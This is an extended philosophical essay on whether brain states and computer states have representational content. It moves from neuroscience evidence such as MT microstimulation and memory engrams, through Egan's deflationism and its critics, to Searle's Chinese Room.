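Suppose a sensor in a hallway turns on a lamp whenever somebody walks past. The sensor's voltage correlates almost perfectly with the presence of people, and the lamp is useful to them. But we can explain everything the device does by saying that a warm body changes the voltage and the voltage closes a switch. If we add that the voltage represents a person, we learn nothing more about how the lamp works. Ramsey calls states like this "relay switches".

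Scientists often say that a cell represents something because it reliably fires when that thing is present. Ramsey replies that the immune system reliably reacts to infections, and nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If reliable reactions were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that specific conditions trigger the states involved in thinking, which hardly anyone would dispute. According to Tonneau's *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), Ramsey thinks the only posits that remain true to the idea of representation are structured ones of the kind the computational theory of mind assumes.

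Some philosophers think Ramsey dismisses detectors too quickly. Ward reports Robert Rupert's view that a detector can be a genuine representation when it belongs to a cognitive system, and that a scientific term need not match ordinary usage. *The physics of representation* argues that any system that behaves adaptively must have inner states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world, because it can't memorize a response to every combination of features. This is a good reason to expect such states in brains, but the sensor's voltage also has a systematic relation to the world. Whether these brain states meet Ramsey's challenge therefore depends on how the rest of the brain uses them.

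### Reading a brain with a decoder

Neuroscientists usually start by varying one feature of a stimulus and recording how a cell responds. In the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex, many cells fire most when something moves in one direction, called the cell's preferred direction. A cell's tuning curve is a graph of its average firing rate for each direction. One cell's firing rate usually isn't enough to identify the direction of motion, since motion 30 degrees to either side of the preferred direction may produce the same rate. Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by recording many cells with different preferred directions.

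Researchers can then train a decoder, a program that works out the stimulus from the activity. The program learns from trials that include both the activity and the correct direction, then has to name the direction on new trials from the activity alone. If it does better than chance, the activity carries information about direction. Failure is harder to interpret because the program may be too simple to find the information, or there may be too little data, as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) explains.

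Successful decoding shows that the experimenter can extract the information, not that the brain uses it. The decoder may perform computations that no later stage of the brain can. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, and a complex enough program could extract it, but the brain needs several more stages of processing to do so. Activity may also spill over from one brain area into another that has no role in the task. A decoder could then succeed in both areas, even though only one affects what the animal does.

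A decoder acts as an interpreter that the experimenter supplies. If decoding were the only evidence that a state had content, that content might exist only relative to the decoder. To show that the content doesn't depend on an interpreter, researchers need evidence about what the brain itself does with the state.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties that people often confuse. A state may carry information; the information may be useful for the creature's goals; it may be in a format that later stages of processing could use; and those stages may actually use it. The retina's information about objects is useful but not yet in a usable format. A rat's brain might contain information about the texture of a maze's walls in an easily usable format. This would be useless if the rat only needed to find its way to the food, but might become useful if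 the rat could climb out.

To test whether a format is usable, researchers often use only linear decoders, which multiply each cell's firing rate by a fixed weight and add up the results. A single cell could do roughly the same with its inputs. The test is imperfect because real cells can also combine inputs nonlinearly and receive input from only some of the cells the decoder reads. Even a perfect test would show only that the brain could use the information.

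Baker and colleagues allow more than one definition of representation, because different projects may need different ones. A computer scientist comparing layers of a network may only care what information each layer contains. But as with the animal's alarm, we can't identify mistakes from information alone. Suppose Anna puts on glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, and reaches left for a cup on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the cup as before, so the amount of information doesn't explain her mistake.

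Knowing a brain area's task would help us tell when its response is an error. If the task of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, is to help identify people, then responding the same way to an electric outlet that looks like a face would be an error. No decoder can establish what the area's task is, so we need other evidence for that.

### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence that neuroscientists give for representations into four kinds, which they first presented in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024). Let *s* be the feature a neural response might represent, *r* the response, and *n* some other feature. H measures how uncertain we are about something, in bits, and I measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Three of the four are then:

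Sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*s*)

Specificity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*r*)

Invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) / H(*r* | *s*)

Sensitivity is high if we can infer the feature *s* from the response, and specificity is high if we can infer the response from *s*. Invariance is high if another feature makes no further difference to the response once we know *s*.

Suppose dots on a screen are equally likely to move up, down, left or right, so that H(*s*) is 2 bits. A cell that fires for vertical motion and stays silent for horizontal motion gives 1 bit about direction, so its sensitivity to direction is 0.5. Its specificity is 1, because direction fully determines its activity. Now suppose the dots are also equally likely to be red or green, and a group of cells has eight patterns of activity, one for each combination of direction and color. We can read the direction from the pattern without error,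 so the group's sensitivity is 1. But H(*r*) is 3 bits, so its specificity is two thirds, and its invariance to color is 0, because color accounts for all the variation that direction leaves.

These measures are reliable only if researchers choose the features well. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, activity that depends on color will appear to depend on ripeness. Researchers can check which feature the activity depends on by including apples that are green when ripe.

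The fourth kind of evidence is functionality, which means that the brain makes the information available to other cognitive processes, such as decision-making. Recordings can suggest this. When monkeys had to report the orientation of a pattern, researchers could predict the reports better than chance from the activity of single cells in the primary visual cortex, even when the pattern had no orientation. Random variation in these cells may therefore have influenced the reports. But activity elsewhere could have influenced both the cells and the reports, so the best evidence comes from changing the cells' activity directly.

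### Moving a monkey's judgment with a current

Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome did this in MT in 1990. They trained monkeys to watch a cloud of dots in which some moved together in one direction and the rest moved at random. The experimenters could make the direction easy or almost impossible to see by changing the proportion of dots that moved together. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions it had seen.

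Cells in MT that have similar preferred directions lie close together, so a weak current through an electrode mostly excites cells that prefer roughly the same direction. The researchers first found the preferred direction at the electrode's tip. On half of the trials, in random order, they then applied a current while the dots were on the screen and stopped it when the dots disappeared, before the monkey was allowed to move its eyes.

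The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices in 30 of 62 experiments, and in 29 of those 30 it shifted them towards the stimulated cells' preferred direction. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 29 of the 30 going that way would be about one in 35 million.

The dots were the same with and without the current, so the current must have caused the difference. Other interventions support the conclusion that monkeys use MT to judge motion. Pohl and colleagues report that chemical lesions in MT specifically impair motion perception. By contrast, stimulating the lateral intraparietal area, which is involved in decisions about where to look, changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. This suggests the two areas contribute differently to the same judgment.

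The experiment doesn't settle what the cells represent. They might represent upward motion in the world, upward motion of an image across the retina, or that the upper light is the one to choose, and the monkey would make the same choice in each case. The experiment also doesn't show whether the current changed how the dots looked to the monkey or only which answer it gave.

### Reactivating a memory in mice

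In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and their colleagues reported a similar intervention on memory. They engineered mice so that cells in part of the hippocampus that were active during a chosen period would make a light-sensitive protein, which let the researchers later switch those cells on by shining light into the brain. They set the period by removing a drug from the mice's food, and gave the mice electric shocks in a box during it.

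They then put the mice in a different box, where they had never had a shock, and turned the light on and off every three minutes. Mice freeze when frightened, and these mice froze more when the light was on. Mice that had been through the same procedure without shocks did not show this increase, so activating cells from just any experience was not enough to cause it.

This result alone doesn't show that the cells represented the first box. They were active while the mice were afraid, so they might simply have triggered freezing. An experiment that Ramirez, Liu and colleagues published in 2013 makes this less likely. They labeled cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, A. The next day they gave the mice shocks in another box, B, while using light to reactivate the cells from A. When the mice later returned to A, they froze more than control mice did, although nothing bad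 had happened to them there. They did not freeze more in a third box, C.

The cells from A therefore took the place of A while the mice were learning. This is much closer to the job Ramsey describes than what a lamp sensor does, because A was absent when the researchers reactivated the cells. It also looks like misrepresentation, since the mice behaved as if A were dangerous. A skeptic could still say that the light linked the cells to fear and that A later switched the same cells on. This would explain the freezing without mentioning content, but the explanation would have to include the connection between those cells and A, which is also why it makes sense to say that they represent A.

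We also don't know which physical thing is the vehicle of the memory. Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that scientists often define vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes of electrical activity, or chemical processes. If light activates certain cells and a memory returns, the cells might contain the memory, or they might only give access to something stored in their connections.

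### Could a relay explain as much?

John Krakauer and William Ramsey doubt that the kind of evidence Pohl and colleagues describe is enough to show that a brain state is a representation. Their paper appeared in a 2026 special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, which Sprevak and Fallon summarize in *Intro to the Symposium*. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that we can explain and predict just as much by treating the brain state as a causal mediator, a state that passes an effect along. On this view, upward motion excites certain MT cells, which affect the monkey's choice, and an electrode can excite the same cells.

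The hallway sensor seems to support this objection. We can infer from its voltage whether somebody is there, little else changes the voltage, and the color of the person's coat makes no difference. If we apply the voltage ourselves, the lamp comes on. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that correlation and an effect on behavior are not enough to establish representation. Pohl and colleagues could reply that not just any effect counts as functionality, since the information has to be available to other cognitive processes, and a lamp has none. But then whether a state is a representation depends mostly on how those processes use it. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence for that use, and suggest looking at how higher-level computations consume the state.

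One could test this in MT by changing what the monkey has to do with the information. Suppose it learned two rules for reporting upward motion, one to look left and the other to look right, and a signal told it which to follow only after the dots had disappeared. If stimulating the "up" cells made it look left under one rule and right under the other, a fixed link between those cells and an eye movement could not explain its choices. Shea accepts that we can always describe the causes without mentioning content. But here the description would have to list a separate causal chain for every rule, whereas the claim that the cells represent upward motion would predict what the monkey would do under a rule it had only just learned.

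### Commands and triggers

Ward applies a similar idea to states that direct action, such as motor commands. These don't need to correlate with anything in the world, so a theory about tracking the environment doesn't cover them. Some of them have effects without representing anything. A heart contraction sends oxygen around the body, but it isn't an instruction to the blood to deliver oxygen. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, but Ward thinks this isn't a command either. She calls such states triggers.

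On her view, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviors. Suppose Anna wants to press an elevator button. She uses a finger if her hand is free and her elbow if she is carrying shopping. A brain state that helps her press the button in either case could represent pressing the button as her goal, but a state that always produces the same twitch of one muscle could not.

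Ward accepts that scientists should therefore attribute content to far fewer directive states. Her requirement excludes the motor neuron, but it may be too easy to meet. A climate-control system can keep a room at 20 degrees by turning on a heater or opening a window, and its temperature setting would seem to qualify. Anyone who thinks such a system has no representations would need to add a further requirement, such as the ability to learn new ways to reach its goal.

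### Inferring what nobody has recorded

The debate about MT starts from cells that scientists can record. In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa argues that scientists also have evidence for representations they have not yet observed, because they can infer them from the behavior they would explain. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had objected in 1957 that people invent inner ideas with exactly the properties needed to explain what somebody says. Aizawa replies that this kind of inference is respectable elsewhere in science, and that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it in their Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve cells.

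Aizawa's other example is Edward Tolman, who proposed in 1948 that rats find their way through mazes using cognitive maps. Tolman based the idea on behavior, and nobody had recorded such a map. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported what scientists now call place cells, and their recordings gave the idea independent support. This answers Skinner's complaint, since the recordings could have failed to fit the idea. It is a weaker answer to Krakauer and Ramsey, who also accept hidden states and deny only that we need to call them representations. Aizawa says that inferring a hypothesis because it explains the evidence doesn't by itself tell us how to choose between rival explanations.

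Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think the debate has concentrated too much on what single neurons encode when they fire. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they say that to posit a neural representation is to posit a latent structure that governs how the whole organism behaves. This structure could take many physical forms. For example, a mouse can remember a box for weeks without continuously thinking about it. Whatever preserves the memory probably isn't a constant pattern of firing, so an experimenter who only recorded firing could miss it. Their proposal gives us new places to look for representations, but a latent structure might also be a complicated set of triggers, so we still have to ask what the organism can do with it.

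### What researchers mean by the word

Scientists may also disagree about the evidence because they have no clear idea of what it is evidence for. To investigate this, Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They sent 14,338 emails and advertised online. They excluded some of the 736 people who completed the survey from the analysis.

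Participants read four short descriptions of experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures such as faces. After each one, they rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. The researchers varied some of the details:

| What differed | Effect on whether people said the activity "represents" |
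|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| The description included the area's role in a wider network, or only the correlation | No significant effect |

In the remaining description, a brain area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that the area had misrepresented the house, and philosophers were less unwilling.

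A large majority in each field said that cognition involves representations. But on average, the neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in these experiments represented the pictures. Their answers clustered around the middle instead of splitting into two opposing camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the pictures or carried information about them. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise, and discuss whether scientists should reform it or stop using it.

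The results are also consistent with a more precise concept, on which representation requires evidence of use. Researchers with this concept should hesitate when told only about a correlation. The description of a wider network might not have persuaded them, because it included no intervention like the one in MT. They could also regard a single response to a house as random noise rather than misrepresentation. The survey does show that these researchers don't treat a reliable response as obviously sufficient for representation, even though *Locating representations in the brain* finds that when neuroscientists make their meaning clear, they often mean only a causal or correlational link to a stimulus.

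Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, think neuroscience needs an imprecise concept for now. Scientists use the concept to help explain how nervous systems produce capacities such as memory and perception, but they don't yet know what a successful explanation will look like. It might involve single cells, networks or changes over time. If philosophers imposed a strict definition today, they might exclude what turns out to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa don't defend every use of the word, and they reject using it just for professional advantage.

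This is a good reason not to settle the definition for the whole field, but researchers can still say what they mean by "represents" in a particular claim. They might mean that direction can be decoded from certain cells, or that the monkey uses those cells to judge direction, and these claims need different evidence.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's own example shows why the difference matters. If you press on your closed eye, you may see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light. Scientists say these cells represent light, not pressure, because they are interested in how the cells contribute to vision. The cells' responses alone don't justify this choice. But the visual system also uses the signals caused by pressure as it would use signals caused by light, which is why you see a spot and don't just feel your finger.

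## Can the sciences of the mind do without real content?

When scientists say that cells in the retina represent light and not pressure, their choice partly reflects their interest in vision. Frances Egan thinks that every attribution of content depends on interests like this. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) she defends deflationism about content, the view that the internal states are real but their content is a description people choose for its usefulness. Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, sums up the view in three claims:

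- A state can be a representation without standing in any special relation to what it represents.
- Content is not essential to a state. A state of the very same kind could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for practical reasons, to describe features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

Egan does not think representations are fictions. She compares their vehicles to genes, which biologists group by what they do. The vehicles have their effects however anyone describes them, so her view also differs from Dennett's, which starts from what predicts a whole creature's behavior.

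### How to find an edge

Egan's main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, published in 1982. When Anna looks at the curb outside the shop, the brightness of the image on her retina changes sharply where the curb ends and the road begins. A filter early in her visual system helps to find such places. If *I* is the image and *G* is a bell-shaped blurring function, the filter computes

∇²(*G* ∗ *I*)

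The star means that the filter blurs the image with *G*, which removes noise. The Laplacian, ∇², then measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. Suppose one row of the blurred image has these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| Change in slope | | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 | −12 | −6 | −2 | |

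Each number in the bottom row is the sum of the brightness values on either side minus twice the brightness at that position. At position 4, for example, this is 12 + 40 − (2 × 20) = 12. The results go from positive to negative at position 5, where the brightness is rising fastest. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing, and his theory uses zero-crossings to detect edges.

The calculation is not specific to light. If the nine numbers were the loudness of a sound at successive moments, the filter would find the moment when the sound was growing louder fastest. Egan suggests that each sense may well have a filter like this, and notes that the filter would compute the same function in a brain in a vat.

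What she calls the theory proper has four parts: the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it, how neurons carry out the algorithm, and general facts about the normal environment. One such fact is that a sharp change in brightness at the same place at several levels of blurring probably marks an object's boundary, or a change in the surface or the lighting. Together, these parts explain why computing the function helps Anna see where the curb is. None of them requires us to say that a state of her visual system represents an edge.

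That statement belongs to what Egan calls the gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability the scientists set out to explain, seeing what is where. It also helps them keep track of a long process, and early on it can stand in for a mechanism they have not yet found. Error also depends on the gloss. If a shadow at dusk triggers the state that curbs normally trigger, the filter has computed its function correctly, and the state is mistaken only if we take it to represent an edge.

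Egan does allow one kind of content into the theory proper. To say that the filter computes a function is to say that its inputs and outputs represent numbers. She calls this mathematical content and distinguishes it from cognitive content, such as *edge*.

### A textbook for two planets

Egan imagines a visual device called Visua to show how cognitive content depends on an audience. Visua's states correlate with edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical device correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the device represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. Readers on Earth find the book confusing. Egan concludes that the content *edge* served to answer questions people on Earth were asking.

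The story shows that the mechanism alone does not determine content, but many realists already accept that. It gives less support to the claim that content depends on our interests, since the environment gives a reason to assign the content *edge* on one planet and *shadow* on the other. The word "edgedow" is only a less specific description of both.

The frog is a better example for Egan, because its environment stays the same. In her view, a scientist studying the frog's place in its ecosystem may say the frog's state means *fly*, one studying how it survives may prefer *food*, and one studying how its visual system works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. Teleosemanticists disagree about which is correct, but Egan thinks each is correct for a particular purpose.

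### Does the explanation leave out what it should explain?

A commenter on Egan's summary objected that scientists start with abilities such as seeing a curb or catching prey, whose descriptions already involve content, rather than starting with neutral mechanisms and adding content afterwards. Egan replied that what a theory explains may involve content even if the explanation doesn't. This seems right as a general point, since biochemists explain life in terms of molecules that are not alive.

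In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies raise a related problem about vehicles. The brain is full of signals, and researchers can find the ones that matter only by looking for activity that correlates with something it might represent. Researchers may start with the firing rate of one cell and end with the timing of spikes across a population, revising the content as they go. Mace and Roskies therefore argue that content is part of the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about content.

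In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that researchers look for a correlation with some feature of the stimulus or the behavior. That correlation is part of the theory, but it isn't content. A guess about content can help someone discover a vehicle without being essential to it. This is a good reply, because what helps people find something often isn't part of what it is.

Oron Shagrir's objection is harder to answer in this way. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is low only when both inputs are low:

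| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means *true* | If low means *true* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True or true: true | False and false: false |
| High | Low | High | True or false: true | False and true: false |
| Low | High | High | False or true: true | True and false: false |
| Low | Low | Low | False or false: false | True and true: true |

The gate computes *or* on one interpretation and *and* on the other. Suppose it controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripper. If high voltage goes with pressure, we explain the arm's movement by saying that the gate computes *or*; if low voltage does, we say it computes *and*. Shagrir argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If he is right, and what they represent is only a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too.

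Egan could say that the causal fact of how the gate is wired to the sensors determines its mathematical content. But then she would be relying on causal facts outside the gate, and a realist will ask why such facts can't also determine whether its content is *edge* or *shadow*.

### Is an uncertain content still a content?

Nico Orlandi (2026) argues in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions of content are clearly wrong, and they are wrong because of how the mechanism works and where the toad lives.

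Orlandi also questions Egan's claim that the same kind of state could have had a different content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tire gauge. Similarly, a filter in the auditory system might compute the same function as one in the visual system, but whether their states are of the same kind is part of the dispute. If we classify states by what they represent, they are of different kinds. Ramsey (2021) argues more generally in *Defending Representation Realism* that deflationary views either fail to describe what scientists do or turn into realism or eliminativism.

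Another criticism concerns the authority of science. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Mazviita Chirimuuta uses Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, which scientists describe, and the space of reasons, in which people justify what they think and do. Chirimuuta argues that scientists restrict their explanations to causal relations. They have therefore not discovered that content is missing, and its absence from their explanations gives us no reason to doubt that people's thoughts have content.

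In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that we have to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. She adds that everyday psychology is about both reasons and causes, because when we use people's beliefs to explain what they do, we also judge whether they are being rational. But this doesn't fully answer Chirimuuta, since Egan's second and third claims apply to beliefs as well as to states of the visual system.

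### Who interprets the theorist?

Egan compares describing a belief to measuring a temperature. When we say a room is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, but the room doesn't contain the number. When we say Anna believes that it is raining, we use a sentence to pick out whatever in her causes her to take an umbrella. In her book, Egan applies this to Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth. We describe one as thinking about water and the other as thinking about XYZ, but both descriptions pick out the same inner state, much as we can give one temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

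*Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that readings on the two scales pick out the same temperature, whereas water and XYZ are different substances. This misses Egan's point, which is about the inner state, not the liquids. But the cases still differ, because we can use either scale for any room, whereas it would be wrong to say that Oscar, who has never left Earth, has beliefs about XYZ. Orlandi similarly observes that choosing a scale seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to attribute.

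A deeper problem resembles the circularity charge against interpretivism. If a scientist's purpose helps determine what Anna's visual states represent, something must determine the content of that purpose, and it can't always be someone else's purpose.

Egan could reply that a scientist's inner states simply cause the scientist to choose one description, and that we can explain this without mentioning the states' content. But the description still has to mean something. Egan says that theorists rely on the meanings of words in public language, which is why they say the frog's state represents a fly and not a temporal stage of a fly. If words get their meanings from thinkers, some thoughts must have content that doesn't come from a gloss.

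### What the realist adds

Realists think that causal facts determine what a state represents. Shea, who holds that content explains why creatures succeed or fail, gives Egan the example of a rat in a maze. The rat sets off from one place, finds food, and so becomes more likely to take the same route again. One of its place cells was firing at the start. This firing correlates with being at that place, but also with a small black dot on the floor there and the angles between the landmarks the rat can see.

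According to Shea, the cell represents the place because being there is what made the route lead to food. The dot would have made no difference. He compares this to a kitchen scale, which responds to an object's mass and not its volume, even though heavier objects are often larger. The same reasoning applies to the frog, since being black is not what makes a fly nourishing. Shea accepts some indeterminacy, because it may be unclear whether the relevant cause is being a fly or being a nutritious flying object.

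Egan objects that the correlations already explain the rat's success, so content adds nothing to the explanation. Shea replies that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. Suppose Anna lifts her foot whenever a certain brain state occurs, whether a curb or a shadow caused the state. She responds equally reliably in both cases, but Shea counts only the response to the curb as a success, because learning or evolution favored responding to real curbs.

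Egan and Shea agree that the vehicles are real, that they correlate with certain things, and that learning and evolution have shaped them. Shea thinks these facts are enough to determine content, at least within narrow limits. Egan thinks we also need the goals of whoever is giving the explanation, partly because those goals determine which ability a state is helping with, and so what counts as an error.

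The realist seems to have the better argument about success. Whether Anna trips doesn't depend on whether scientists choose to study how she avoids it. Egan has a stronger point about the different rules that realists use. Shea's rule makes sense if content is supposed to explain success, and Neander's if it is supposed to explain how the brain processes visual information. If both rules pick out real relations, a realist may have to accept that the frog's state has two contents, each useful for a different explanation. This is close to Egan's position, although both contents would exist whether or not anyone wanted either explanation.

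### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin draw a more radical conclusion from the difficulties facing theories of content. They are enactivists, who explain basic cognition by a creature's active engagement with its surroundings. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they discuss what they call the hard problem of content, which is to explain, using only facts that natural science accepts, how a state can represent things as being a certain way.

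Tree rings vary with a tree's age but, like Grice's measles spots, they can't be false, so covariation is not content. Hutto and Myin say the same of shared structure. They think adding a biological function doesn't turn either into content, because we can explain how a creature deals with its surroundings without mentioning content, and because a function sets a standard for doing something properly, not a standard of truth. They conclude that basic minds have no content, so a frog's state can be directed at flies, and can fail to do its job, without representing anything about flies.

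On Hutto and Myin's account, content arises when people take part in social practices, especially language, and hold themselves to standards that go beyond their own responses. They argue that people can learn these practices without already having thoughts with content, because learning them requires only the directedness that basic minds have.

Critics object that if the hard problem of content defeats other naturalistic theories, it should defeat Hutto and Myin's too. Hutto and Myin answer that they can draw on more sciences than their rivals, including anthropology and developmental psychology. But this doesn't meet the objection, because people correcting one another's noises is also a natural process, and Hutto and Myin still have to explain why it creates a standard of truth when natural selection does not.

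Teleosemanticists think selection can create such a standard. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, point out that a correlation holds between types of things, whereas Millikan's theory depends on a mapping that each particular signal is supposed to fit. If a bee's dance is supposed to correspond to nectar 400 meters away but the nectar is 700 meters away, the dance doesn't fit the mapping, even if no bee has ever performed exactly that dance before.

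Whether a bee's dance matches the location of the nectar is different from whether it helps the bees. Foragers can follow an accurate dance and fail because a storm blows them off course, or follow an inaccurate one and find the nectar by luck. So although Hutto and Myin could call a mismatch a failure of function instead of a falsehood, the standard of matching the nectar's location looks a lot like truth.

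Hutto and Myin also require a state with content to represent its object in a particular way, just as Lois can think of one man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan can explain such cases without this requirement. Even if Millikan can't explain Lois's thoughts, it isn't clear why a bee's dance should meet the requirement.

Hutto and Myin are closer to Egan on the edge detector than they may appear. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if deflationists are right, some cognition has no content. Egan prefers to keep attributing content to such states, as long as we remember that the content belongs to the gloss.

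### Could nothing have content?

The most extreme position is that nothing has content, not even thoughts or sentences. Alex Rosenberg defends a view of this kind. He asks how a clump of matter, such as a brain, could be about something else in the universe, and holds that a naturalist must answer in purely physical terms. He thinks that natural selection is the only process that could explain this, but that selection never gives a brain state one definite proposition as its content.

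Veit (2026), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, distinguishes the view that nothing is about anything from the better-known view of Paul and Patricia Churchland, who deny that there are states such as beliefs but do not necessarily deny all content. Veit argues that the broader view deserves more attention. He thinks naturalists need to defend a third-person approach to the mind, and that they could do this by either explaining content or rejecting it. His argument is a reason to take the view seriously, but it is not evidence that the view is true.

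Many philosophers think the view refutes itself:

1. Someone who defends it asserts that nothing has content.
2. An assertion has content, because it is true or false depending on how things are.
3. So if anyone has asserted the view, it is false.

The usual reply is that the second step assumes what eliminativists deny. In 1981 Paul Churchland compared a similar objection to an argument for vital spirit. Suppose somebody says that living things contain no vital spirit. A critic could reply that if this were true, the speaker would be dead and so could not have said anything meaningful. The critic's argument fails because it assumes that life requires vital spirit.

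The comparison with vital spirit works better for beliefs than for content in general. Someone who rejects vital spirit can describe the chemistry that keeps a speaker alive, but an eliminativist about all content has to say what makes a theory better than its denial without calling it true, accurate or supported by evidence. It isn't enough to say that hearing the theory changes people's brains in ways that help them cope with the world, because a false theory could do that too, and the eliminativist can't explain how a true theory differs from a useful false one.

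The objection that denying all content is self-refuting shows only that nobody can correctly assert that nothing has content. Similarly, "There are no sentences" can't be true when somebody writes it down, but there were no sentences before there were people. The objection doesn't show that brain states have content, since the assertion would be false even if only sentences had content. Nor does the objection explain how anything could have content.

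### A shadow that looks like a curb

Suppose Anna is walking home at dusk. A shadow on the pavement triggers the state that curbs normally trigger, and she lifts her foot to step over nothing. All four positions accept that the state is real, that it usually goes with edges, and that it made her lift her foot. They differ about the rest:

| Position | Does the state represent an edge? | Was it mistaken? | What depends on people? |
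|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, because of its causes, effects and history | Yes | Which states scientists choose to study |
| Egan's deflationism | Yes, relative to a gloss | Yes, relative to the same gloss | The choice of *edge* over, say, *change in brightness* |
| Hutto and Myin's enactivism | No, though it is directed at edges | It failed to do its job but was not false | The content of what Anna says, which comes from shared practices |
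| Eliminativism about all content | No | No | The habit of talking about content, which describes nothing real |

A realist doesn't have to say that every stage of Anna's visual system represents edges. Shea notes that early signals usually serve several purposes, which favors contents closer to the stimulus. The filter's output might therefore represent a change in brightness, and a later state might represent the curb. If so, only the later state was mistaken at dusk, because the brightness did change where the shadow began.

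## Does a computer have any content that its users do not supply?

If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, it displays "4". The figure on the screen seems to mean a number only because people read it that way, as with the words on Anna's shopping list. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that any content a computer's internal states appear to have is likewise in the minds of the people who program and use it. If he is right, a program cannot give brain states original content.

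### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it stored a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a view Searle called strong AI.

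Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on the symbols' shapes. The people outside call one batch a "script", another a "story" and a third "questions", and they call the symbols he hands out "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them.

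1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room.
3. Searle does not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle also concluded that the symbols have syntax (shapes and rules for combining them) but no semantics (meaning). *Understanding the Chinese Room* quotes a later version of the argument that leaves out the room. Its premises are that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone is not enough for content. The conclusion is that programs are not enough for minds.

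### The system and the robot

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Even if the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that no part of him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes David Cole's thought experiment, in which each of his own neurons is conscious. If the neurons understood only Chinese, they could together produce somebody who understood only English. So the man's not understanding Chinese doesn't settle whether the system understands it.

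Searle's better answer is that the part of him dealing with English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part dealing with Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which, and nothing connects its symbols to food.

The robot reply adds this connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he produces move the legs. He doesn't know this, so he doesn't see what is in front of the robot or intend to walk anywhere.

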